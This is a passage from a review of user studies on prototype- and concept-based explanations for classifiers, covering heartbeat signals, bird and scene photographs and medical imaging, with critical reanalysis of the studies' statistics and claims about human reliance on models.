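Obermair and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations, rather than which ones they liked. They used two datasets with two classes each. One, ECG200, contains normal heartbeats and heartbeats that show ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply. The other is artificial and imitates noisy machine sensors. For each dataset, participants saw four labelled signals, two per class, and then labelled new ones. The four signals came from one of three methods.

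In the first method, Obermair and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional classifier, grouped its latent vectors with k-means and used the real signal nearest to each of four cluster centres as an example. Unlike ExMatchina's examples, these are the same for every input.

The second uses a purpose-built prototype network. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues, 2019) takes Li and colleagues' network for whole-image prototypes and adds a penalty that keeps the prototypes apart. Without the penalty, prototypes of overlapping classes tend to become extreme cases. The penalty raised accuracy on heartbeats of preterm infants from 92.1% to 93.1%.

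This network was unstable in Obermair and colleagues' tests. Over five training runs on ECG200, its accuracy averaged 79.7% with a standard deviation of 10.8 points, while the ordinary classifier averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For each model, the researchers kept the run with the lowest loss.

The third method leaves the ordinary classifier unchanged and trains a separate autoencoder to explain it. Like Li and colleagues' network, the autoencoder has an encoder g and a decoder h, which together rebuild each signal x. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

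R = average of (x − h(g(x)))²

C = −sum of log f(h(g(x))), where f is the classifier's probability for the class it predicted for x

S = average of cᵢ · cⱼ over all pairs of different cluster centres

R makes the rebuilt signal resemble the original. C makes the classifier assign the rebuilt signal to the same class as the original. S keeps the prototypes distinct by penalising centres that point in similar directions.

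Obermair and colleagues say C is meant to recreate the classifier's exact output, but the formula uses only the predicted class. If the classifier gives that class a probability of 0.6 for both the original and the rebuilt signal, the loss is 0.51. If the rebuilt signal's probability rises to 0.99, the loss falls to 0.01. Minimizing C therefore favors rebuilt signals that get a higher probability for the predicted class than the originals did.

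The cluster centres in S come from k-means, which runs on every batch of training signals. After training, the decoder turns the four final centres into signals, and the classifier labels them. These signals are the prototypes that participants saw.

### A latent space that belongs to the explainer

The autoencoder's prototypes lie in its own latent space, not the classifier's. The classifier influences them only through C, so two signals may share a prototype because they look alike, even if the classifier represents them differently.

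For example, in Obermair and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the classifier only had to decide whether a digit was a three, yet the ten prototypes represented all the digits, with some overlap between fours and nines. The task did not require distinguishing a one from a seven, but the prototypes showed both because the autoencoder also had to reconstruct the images.

For time series, the encoder is a single linear layer followed by normalisation. Ignoring the normalisation, the average of several latent vectors is the latent vector of the average signal. A prototype is therefore roughly the decoder's reconstruction of a cluster's average signal, in which much of the random noise cancels out.

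Averaging can also blur peaks that occur at different times. This is a minor problem in ECG200, where each signal covers the same part of a single heartbeat, but it could be serious in longer recordings. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) criticises existing prototype methods for lacking the precise alignment in time that complex heart rhythms require.

Obermair and colleagues also measured how well each latent space preserves the similarities between signals. For each signal, they converted its distances to all the others into probabilities, with higher values for closer signals. They did this once for the raw signals and once for the latent vectors, then added up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two sets of probabilities, so lower totals are better.

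On ECG200, the autoencoder scored 0.2, the ordinary classifier 2.3 and the purpose-built network 2.1 (lower is better). The autoencoder had the best score on all 12 datasets tested. On a second version of the measure, which replaces each signal with its nearest prototype or example, the autoencoder was best on six datasets, real examples on four and the purpose-built network on two.

Neither measure uses the classifier's predictions, so they show that the autoencoder represents the data well, but not whether it represents the classifier well. A classifier has to change which signals lie close together to separate two similar-looking heartbeats of different classes, and both measures penalize that change.

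An explainer with its own latent space still has advantages. Obermair and colleagues argue that a classifier's latent vectors are poorly suited to generating a signal, because training for classification discards details that a decoder needs. An explainer with its own latent space can also explain classifiers that have no latent vectors. For example, ABELE, which Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, can explain a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees.

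ABELE uses an autoencoder to generate images similar to the input and has the classifier label them. It then fits a small decision tree to the labels and shows images on either side of the tree's boundary. ABELE needs only the classifier's predictions, while Obermair and colleagues' method also needs gradients through the classifier to train the autoencoder on C.

A separate latent space also allows a direct test of what affects the prediction. In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model encodes from why it makes a prediction. They train a sparse autoencoder on time series, change one concept in its latent space, decode the result and observe how the original model's output changes. They prove that this procedure correctly ranks two changes by their effect on the model if the approximation errors are small enough. Obermair and colleagues could have changed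 parts of their prototypes in the same way to test whether, for example, the low peak in an ischaemic heartbeat determines its label.

### How well people labelled new signals

The participants were students and research staff who worked on safety-critical applications. After exclusions, 73 people remained. Each had labelled 15 signals from each dataset, giving 2,190 answers in total. The analysis used only each person's first survey, so nobody's results combined different kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

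| Explanations | Heartbeats | Artificial signals | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder prototypes | 75.8% | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Real examples | 68.1% | 79.4% | 73.8% |
| Purpose-built network's prototypes | 64.3% | 70.1% | 67.2% |

Obermair and colleagues, who work on predicting failures in particle accelerators, conclude that autoencoder prototypes are generally preferable for experts in fields like theirs. They recommend examples instead when prototypes become too abstract. On the artificial data, people without machine-learning knowledge scored 80.0% with examples and 78.5% with autoencoder prototypes.

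That last difference is too small to support advice about audiences. The 95% intervals, ±6.4 and ±6.9 points, overlap almost completely, and judging by their widths, the groups had only about ten and nine people. On heartbeats, the same groups did better with the prototypes, at 77.8% against 71.3%.

The main comparison is also less certain than the paper suggests. Obermair and colleagues support it with intervals that don't overlap, but these intervals are too narrow for the number of answers. Their formula for an interval of ±w around a proportion p implies this many answers:

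n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

For people with machine-learning knowledge who saw examples, p is 0.723 and w is 0.044, which gives about 397 answers. The same calculation gives about 294 answers for those without such knowledge. The total of 691 fits 23 people with 30 answers each. This method also implies 23 people for the purpose-built network and 27 for the autoencoder, bringing the total to 73 people.

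| Explanations | Implied answers | Printed interval | Recomputed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder prototypes | 810 | 79.3% ± 2.2 | 79.3% ± 2.8 |
| Real examples | 690 | 73.8% ± 2.4 | 73.8% ± 3.3 |
| Purpose-built network's prototypes | 690 | 67.2% ± 2.4 | 67.2% ± 3.5 |

The printed intervals would require about 4,000 answers, but the researchers collected only 3,480 even before exclusions. The recomputed interval for examples extends up to 77.1%, and the one for autoencoder prototypes extends down to 76.5%, so the two overlap slightly. The difference could still be significant. The prototypes lead by 5.5 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points if all answers were independent.

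The answers are not independent, though, because each person gave 30 of them and some people are better at the task than others. If people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error grows to about 7 points, and the lead over examples could be due to chance. Even a standard deviation of slightly more than 6 points would make that lead non-significant. The autoencoder's 12-point lead over the purpose-built network remains significant even with the 7-point margin.

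The study had no group without explanations. People in such a group would probably have scored close to 50% on the artificial signals, since they would have had no way to know which shapes belonged to which class. So people almost certainly learned something from the explanations. A more useful control would have been four randomly chosen signals with labels, or the plain average of each cluster. If averages had worked as well, the benefit would have come from removing noise, and the autoencoder would have been unnecessary.

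The task also shows little about whether people understood the classifier. Obermair and colleagues count an answer as right if it matches the classifier's prediction. But the classifier labels about 84% of the heartbeats and nearly all of the artificial signals correctly, so a person who learned only the true classes would score well. Someone who has to decide when to overrule a classifier needs to anticipate its mistakes. Only the cases it gets wrong can show whether people learned to do this, and the study doesn't report those cases separately.

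### Typical recordings from different kinds of training

Unlike the examples, the autoencoder's prototypes were artificial and came from a latent space that has to preserve the signal as well as its class. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the second difference, because all the prototypes it compared were real ECG segments.

One of their networks learned its prototypes from unlabelled ECGs. The researchers then assigned each prototype to a diagnosis and replaced it with the most similar real segment from a patient with that diagnosis. The other network learned its prototypes from labelled ECGs, as ProtoPNet does with photographs. Seven final-year medical students judged the results without knowing which network had produced them.

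| Judgement | Learned without labels | Learned with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Prototype is a convincing match for the patient's ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% |

The reported p-value of 0.0156 is the lowest possible in the exact two-sided test with seven people, so all seven students must have rated the prototypes learned without labels higher on both questions. But the network trained with labels was more accurate on this dataset.

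This result supports Obermair and colleagues' argument that training for classification can discard what makes a case look typical. It also suggests that the examples in their study may have done worse because of how the method selected them, not because they were real. A real heartbeat chosen through the autoencoder's latent space might have worked as well as a decoded prototype. But Song and colleagues showed the students only correct predictions, so we can't tell from their study whether more typical prototypes help people notice a wrong diagnosis or make people more likely to believe it.

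## What people preferred and what helped them with birds and scenes

An explanation can convince people without helping them, with photographs as well as heartbeats. If a museum's bird classifier shows visitors an explanation beside each identification, calling that explanation "useful" could mean four things.

| Meaning of "useful" | What would show it |
|---|---|
| People like it | Visitors choose it over other explanations |
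| People understand it | Visitors can say what it tells them, such as which parts of the bird counted |
| It helps people predict the model | Visitors can tell which species the classifier will name for a new photograph |
| It helps people catch errors | Visitors reject the identifications that are wrong |

A neat row of matching bird parts might please visitors and still persuade them that a wrong identification is right.

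### What users of a bird app liked

Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 of its users, from beginners to ornithologists, for *Help Me Help the AI*. Each user saw three real identifications, one right and two wrong, with four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of named concepts with scores, and matching pairs of boxed parts in the style of ProtoPNet. The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they used mock-up explanations and told the participants that they were mock-ups.

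Fourteen people named prototypes as a favourite. They liked that prototypes, like concepts, divide a bird into parts, which is how birders identify birds and teach each other. Prototypes also mark the parts in the user's own photograph and require no vocabulary. Most complaints were minor. The display looked cluttered on a small screen, some matches were ambiguous, and others, such as those between feet, were uninteresting because few species differ there.

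People also liked concepts, but they found "long beak" and "white body" too general and the numbers confusing. One person asked whether 1.7 was good. Examples were easy to understand but didn't show which features had mattered, and they added little to the photographs Merlin already displays. Opinions on heatmaps were the most divided, and people often said they just highlighted the whole bird. In Jeyakumar and colleagues' study, people preferred examples as explanations for photographs, but the only alternatives were different kinds of highlighting.

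Fourteen participants wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves, while seven wanted to use them to decide when to trust the app. An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to help people learn, since a birder can learn something from a matching wing bar even if the classifier relied on the background. But one participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong identification would teach beginners the wrong thing.

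The interviews used mock-ups, so they show which format people liked but not whether they would like the output of a trained prototype network. The mock-ups did include some poor matches. One participant noticed a match on part of a tree and wanted a way to report it.

Four people suggested combining prototypes with concepts. Kim, Watkins and colleagues propose letting users tap a boxed part to see the matching prototype and a short caption describing, for example, white stripes on the folded wing. They would have birders choose the prototypes and leave out the feet.

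Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tried something similar with 24 people. They made mock-up heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for bird photographs and presented each in a static version and three interactive ones:

- **Filtering:** a slider hides or shows parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- **Overlays:** pointing at a heatmap or prototype brings up the name of the nearest body part, and pointing at a concept marks its place in the photograph.
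- **Counterfactuals:** menus change the bird, for example from a red wing to a blue one, and the explanation and prediction change with it.

Participants significantly preferred overlays to both the static version and the counterfactuals. Overlays name the prototypes and show where the concepts are. The ranking covers all three kinds of explanation together, so it doesn't show whether people preferred prototypes or concepts.

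The counterfactuals had six menus with two options each, which made 64 possible birds, and half of the participants found them overwhelming. Yet 20 of the 24 found them useful for understanding the model's reasoning. The static concept display had confused 16 people, and six worked out what it meant by editing the bird. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one feature at a time and changed it back before trying another. Even so, their ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between the four versions.

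### Judging predictions with ProtoPNet and ProtoTree

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) used explanations from trained models. They ran 19 online studies with 50 people each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They tested ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, Grad-CAM heatmaps and BagNet, which adds up evidence from small areas of the image and displays it as a heatmap. They hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations.

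In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table shows the results for birds.

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

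With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet did best, but a museum visitor who accepts 54% of the errors is a poor safeguard. With ProtoTree, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. (Borycki and colleagues' figures for ProtoPNet and Grad-CAM, in their comparison with EPIC, match the results of this task.)

Kim, Meister and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. The study doesn't show that explanations increased trust, though, because no group judged predictions without them. Participants may have assumed that a classifier is usually right.

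In the other task, people saw explanations for four species and chose the species they thought was correct. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On photographs that the models had classified correctly, people chose the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Grad-CAM, which had done badly in the first task, did best at 71.2%.

The study doesn't give results for the two prototype networks on misclassified photographs. On these, participants' accuracy fell to 26.4% with Grad-CAM and 32.0% with BagNet. The 54.5% for ProtoPNet therefore shows that people can often recognise the right explanation when the network is right, but not that they would notice when it is wrong.

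Participants saw simplified explanations. For ProtoPNet, they saw mainly the matching patches, without most technical details such as the similarity scores. ProtoTree can take up to ten decisions to reach a species, but participants made only the last two because the full tree had overwhelmed people in a pilot study.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and grouping the prototypes by class misrepresents the way many of these networks decide. It also considers people's fine-grained ratings unreliable. The first objection is fair, since the study didn't test the complete explanations. But if the scores had been visible, participants could have picked the species with the highest total without looking at the bird.

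Confusion about decision trees doesn't seem to explain ProtoTree's poor results, since people answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly. When the researchers changed the first task and asked people to mark the first step they disagreed with, people still couldn't tell good decisions from bad ones significantly better than by guessing (52.8% accuracy).

One reason may be that the networks' similarity scores differed from the participants' judgments of similarity. For ProtoTree, the correlation between the two was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was significant. The reported p-values are consistent with only ten data points, so the ProtoPNet result is too imprecise to show agreement or disagreement.

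Participants rated their own understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after they learned how well they had done. They still wanted explanations. On average, they would give them up only if a model was 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk ones such as driving.

### How labelled photographs shape concept explanations

Concept methods such as TCAV need a probe dataset, a collection of photographs that people have labelled with concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They used two, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same ResNet-18, which was trained to recognise 365 kinds of scenes.

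Their simplest method fits a weighted sum of the labelled concepts to the network's predictions. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal. With Pascal, "dog" was also important for cornfields. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

TCAV's directions also changed with the dataset. For 32 concepts that the two datasets share, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.078, so they were nearly at right angles, although both sets detected their concepts well. A third method, NetDissect, names individual units after the concepts that activate them. About half of the 123 units tested received very different names when the dataset changed. One was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

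Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the classification head on a probe dataset's photographs to copy the network's original predictions, which tested how much of the network's behaviour the dataset could capture at best. The new head used the full latent vectors, not just the concept labels, but it matched only 63.7% of the predictions with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k. They recommend probe photographs that resemble the network's training data. For the museum, that means labelling concepts in its own bird photographs instead of borrowing a general collection.

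They also questioned whether the concepts are simple enough to explain the classes. If a network recognises a bedroom by its bed, "bed" should be easier to learn than "bedroom". They measured how easy each was to learn with normalised average precision, which scores how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones and adjusts for some concepts being rarer than others.

| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
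|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Birds | 2.3% | 65.9% |

One method explained "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. All five were harder to learn than "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for toilet and 18.8% for shower. This makes it less likely that the network recognises the objects first and infers the room from them.

The comparison is uneven because the class scores come from networks trained to recognise those classes, whereas the concept scores come from linear classifiers added to a network trained on ImageNet. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, which were trained on the bird concepts, detected those concepts more accurately than added classifiers did. The low scores are therefore mainly a reason for caution when using concepts to explain networks that weren't trained on them.

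### Guessing the network's answer from concepts or examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested 125 people on photographs of scenes. Those in the concept groups ticked the concepts they saw in each photograph, which updated the scores for four possible classes. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per photograph |
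|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Examples | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

People predicted the network's answer about as well from examples as from concepts, and much faster. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The groups given 8 concepts and given examples had only 25 people each, and individual results varied widely. The 4.8-point difference between the groups has a standard error of about 7.7 points, so either type of explanation could still have a substantial advantage.

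The researchers also calculated the accuracy figures for concepts indirectly, by working out which class would score highest given the concepts each person had ticked. They used only photographs for which ticking every concept correctly would give the network's answer, so every error came from concepts that people missed or wrongly ticked. The ticking task also explains the time difference, because people in the concept groups had to judge every concept. A concept bottleneck model would fill in the list itself, and people would only have to read it.

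In a separate question, people chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing that longer ones matched more of the network's predictions. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. This limit reflects people's preferences and the effort required rather than prediction accuracy, which hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. Koh and colleagues' bird model uses 112 concepts, well above the limit.

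### Learning to predict a classifier

In another test of prediction, people study photographs with explanations and the classifier's answers, then predict its answers for new photographs without explanations. To do well, they have to learn something about the classifier that carries over to new cases. *CRAFT* (2022) used this test with five photographs for training and seven for testing.

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 465 people, each of whom saw one kind of explanation or none. Its method, also called VisionLogic, selects the few latent units whose contributions are enough to reproduce a prediction. For each one, it then blurs areas of the photograph until it finds an area that switches the unit off when blurred. ACE and CRAFT, the two methods compared with it, don't check in this way which area a unit depends on.

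The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer, averaged over three sessions.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Heatmaps | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

In the husky task, which tests whether people can discover a bias in the classifier, VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative, including no explanation. In the otter task, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but Geng and colleagues don't report a significant gain over no explanation. People who saw no explanation were already right 89% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

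In the fox task, which was meant to test whether people understand the classifier's failures, no explanation raised accuracy above the level people reached without one. This is the most relevant result for a museum that wants visitors to catch errors. ACE and CRAFT didn't clearly improve predictions in any of the three tasks.

VisionLogic's success in the husky task suggests that concept explanations can help people learn how a classifier behaves. The test included no prototype method, so it doesn't show that concepts work better than prototypes.

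### When people prefer the less helpful explanation

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) measured preference and performance in the same people. The 26 participants judged either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which profession a short biography described. Neither task involved images. Participants decided 16 cases alone, then the same cases with a model's prediction and one of two kinds of explanation.

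Feature-based explanations showed how much each fact or word counted toward the prediction, like a list of concepts with scores. Example-based explanations showed the two most similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the model got wrong, so its accuracy was 62.5%.

| Task | Alone | With features | With examples |
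|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

People shown examples did better than the model alone and better than people working alone, although the improvement over people working alone was only marginally significant on the income task. Feature-based explanations made people follow the model more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

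People's preferences didn't match these results. Eleven participants preferred features, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the 11 who preferred features did better with examples. Some liked features because they were quick to read and guided their attention. Each person made only eight decisions with each kind of explanation, so any one person's difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The result shows that asking people is a poor way to find out what helps them, though not that they prefer what harms them.

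The true answers seem to explain much of the benefit of examples. In 23 decisions, the model had been wrong about both similar cases, and it was wrong about the new case in all 23. People reached the right answer in 20 of these, but in only 14 of the other 55 decisions where the model was wrong. People can treat mistakes on two similar cases as a warning without knowing which features the model relied on.

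A ProtoPNet patch gives no such warning, and neither did the example photographs in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, which showed only scenes that the network had assigned to a class. A museum could add this warning by showing the most similar photographs, each labeled with its true species and the classifier's answer. These photographs would have to be kept out of training, because a bird classifier gets nearly all of its training photographs right, so they would rarely show its mistakes.

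## Clinicians working with prototype and concept explanations

Clinicians usually have a word for what two matching image patches share, whereas a museum visitor comparing wing patches may not. Radiologists, for example, call the edge of a lung nodule smooth or spiculated (spiky), and they learn such signs from example images. Clinicians can also make their own diagnosis before looking at the model's. These skills should make both kinds of explanation easier to use, but they also give clinicians firm expectations of what an explanation should show.

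### Estimating the age of a fetus

Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring structures such as the head and comparing the measurements with a growth chart. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar instead estimated it by eye from ultrasound images of the head. Each clinician judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least 24 hours apart. The first stage showed only the image, the second added a model's estimate, and the third added prototype explanations.

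The model was an adapted ProtoPNet, which compares image parts with learned patches. It chose among 13 ranges covering 13 to 42 weeks, such as "18–20 weeks". After the researchers removed its smaller weights, four prototypes showed 80% of the model's evidence on average, up from 42%.

| | Image alone | With estimate | With estimate and prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
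| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The weight of advice measures how far clinicians moved from their first answer towards the model's. Someone who first says 30 weeks, sees an estimate of 26 and settles on 27 has moved three of the four weeks, which gives 0.75.

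Seeing the model's estimate significantly reduced the clinicians' error, by 7.8 days. Adding the prototypes reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. The prototypes significantly increased confidence, but not reliance or trust. The model's own error was 9.4 days, so clinicians who copied its estimate would have had a smaller error than the group's average at every stage.

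Results varied widely between clinicians. With the prototypes added, six improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. A 95% interval calculated from the ten individual changes runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit. It also can't separate the effect of the prototypes from the effect of practice, because everyone saw the prototypes last. A second group that repeated the task with the estimate alone would have shown how much people improve from practice.

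For five of the clinicians, the study describes both how often they agreed with the model and how their error changed.

| Clinician | Agreement before and after prototypes | Change in error | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49%, 98% | −7.1 days | Showed where the model looked and raised trust |
| 1 | 29%, 37% | −7.1 days | Suggested where to look, but sometimes completely off |
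| 4 | 100%, 100% | −1.1 days | Helped |
| 6 | 100%, 100% | +0.4 days | Not very useful; proof of accuracy would be enough |
| 8 | 97%, 69% | +4.4 days | Lost interest and stopped revealing the predictions |

Clinician 0 probably improved mainly by following a more accurate model more often, and clinician 8 got worse by ignoring it. In both cases, the explanation changed the clinician's error by changing how much they used the prediction. Clinician 1 was an exception, improving a lot while agreeing with the model only slightly more often.

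Some of the individual differences may be due to chance. The standard deviation of errors between clinicians fell from 6.6 days to 4.2. Together with the individual changes, this implies that clinicians with the largest errors in the second stage tended to improve most (a correlation of about −0.8). Unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, whatever people are shown. But clinicians who had mostly ignored the model also had the most to gain from being persuaded to use it.

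Nicolson and colleagues count reliance as appropriate if a clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is closer to the truth than the clinician's first answer, and doesn't otherwise. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases with the estimate and 69.2% with the prototypes, again not a significant difference. In the last stage, clinicians ignored a better estimate about twice as often as they followed a worse one. More trust would therefore have helped this group, but the prototypes didn't increase it. The clinicians' average comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice also fell, from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it.

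### When the model is wrong

The opposite problem, too much trust, matters more when a model makes many mistakes. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) tested six radiologists on 36 lung nodules, half of which the model had misclassified. The model, Proto-Caps, scores named attributes such as roundness and spiculation, and stores prototypes for each attribute. Viewers can therefore see which attribute a prototype is meant to illustrate, unlike with an ordinary ProtoPNet.

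The radiologists saw 12 nodules with only the predicted malignancy, 12 with attribute scores added, and 12 with both scores and prototypes. They were most accurate with both when the model was right, and least accurate with both when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, they were about as accurate with scores alone as with no explanation. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as they were shown more explanation.

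The pattern is plausible, but each format was tested on different nodules. The results for wrong predictions come from six nodules per format, so a few misleading ones could have made the prototypes look harmful. The radiologists also worked from a single flat slice, without the patient's history, which may have made them easier to sway.

Five of the six said the scores helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same of the prototypes. Some described the explanations as a second opinion or a reminder of signs to check. Such a reminder can be useful even if it also makes a wrong prediction more persuasive.

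Other studies can't separate these effects. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system* (2024), nine radiologists first read breast ultrasound images alone, then received prototypes, contribution scores and the predicted risk together. Any improvement could have come from the predicted risk alone.

### Two radiologists rate a network's prototypes

In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, Berti, Scapicchio and colleagues (2025) trained a ProtoPNet to tell benign from cancerous lesions in digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray images from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. Two radiologists then rated the prototypes from 1 to 5.

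| What they rated | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical meaning of five benign prototypes | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Clinical meaning of five malignant prototypes | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Agreement with 22 of the network's matches | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Trust in 22 explained classifications | 2.9 | 2.2 |

Both radiologists found the malignant prototypes less meaningful than the benign ones, a worrying result for a network meant to detect cancer. The network had only 200 scans from 101 patients to learn from, and its balanced accuracy was 0.70, where guessing would give 0.50. Its prototypes may be poor because it had not learned the task well, in which case the ratings are weak evidence about prototypes in general.

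Ratings from two radiologists are very weak evidence of how radiologists in general would respond. Their trust ratings differ by 0.7 points and average only 0.45 points below the middle of the scale, so a third radiologist could easily have changed the verdict from slightly negative to neutral. The two raters also appear to have co-written the paper. Even a small panel can follow a more careful procedure. For *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* (2024), three pathologists rated prototypes independently, without knowing which experiment each came from.

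Ratings like these measure whether prototypes make sense to an expert, which is closest to understanding among the four meanings of "useful". They don't show whether prototypes would help anyone diagnose better or catch more errors.

### What the 2026 review counts as an example

Evidence about explanations is scarce compared with the number of methods. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* (2026), only 17 of 387 studies in that field evaluated their explanations rather than just presenting them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies from across medical imaging in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The review includes neither the gestational age study nor the tomosynthesis study.

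Heatmaps and related methods, which 37 of the studies used, often received good ratings for clarity and trust but seldom improved decisions in the more rigorous studies. In one of these, which resembles the gestational age study, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added (Jin et al., 2024). The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians who received predictions with heatmaps didn't change their diagnoses.

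The review associates example-based and concept-based methods with better outcomes in several studies, including better decisions. But its "example-based" group covers quite different things:

| Explanation | Studies in the review's table of methods |
|---|---|
| Counterfactuals, mostly images altered to change the prediction | 5 |
| Training cases that influenced the prediction | 2 |
| ProtoPNet and related networks | 2 |
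| PCX, which clusters contributions into prototypes | 1 |

Only the last three studies tested prototypes, and none of the group's good results on decisions came from them. Those results came mainly from two studies by Cabitza and colleagues. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar cases, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such formats work because people have to compare alternatives. A ProtoPNet that shows only matches for its own prediction doesn't require this comparison.

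One of the three prototype studies is the lung nodule study by Gallée and colleagues. The review discusses that study's warning about misplaced confidence in its passage on heatmaps, and this placement makes the example-based group look safer than it is.

The review's "strongest evidence" for examples comes from *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022). The paper trained a generator to alter a chest X-ray until a classifier's output switched between "normal" and "pneumonia", while keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible. A viewer can compare the two versions to see what would have changed the output. People who saw these images reported more trust and satisfaction than people who saw heatmaps.

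The study was large and carefully planned, but its 118 participants were online crowdworkers, whom Mertes and colleagues chose as medical non-experts. They make up about one in seven of the 861 "clinicians" in the review. Their task was to predict the classifier's answer, so the result doesn't show that altered images help doctors diagnose. It also provides no evidence about prototypes.

Ud Din and colleagues rate the risk of bias as high in 31 studies, moderate in 13 and low in 8. These ratings and their counts of study designs each add up to 52, so they probably counted one study twice. They rate any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk, and any with 10 to 19 as moderate at best. The tomosynthesis study would therefore be high risk, and the gestational age study moderate at best. None of the three prototype studies is among the eight rated low risk.

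Few of the 51 studies examined safety. Six directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of those reported a positive effect. Of the 22 that directly measured clinical usefulness, 20 reported a positive effect.

### Concepts that clinicians already use

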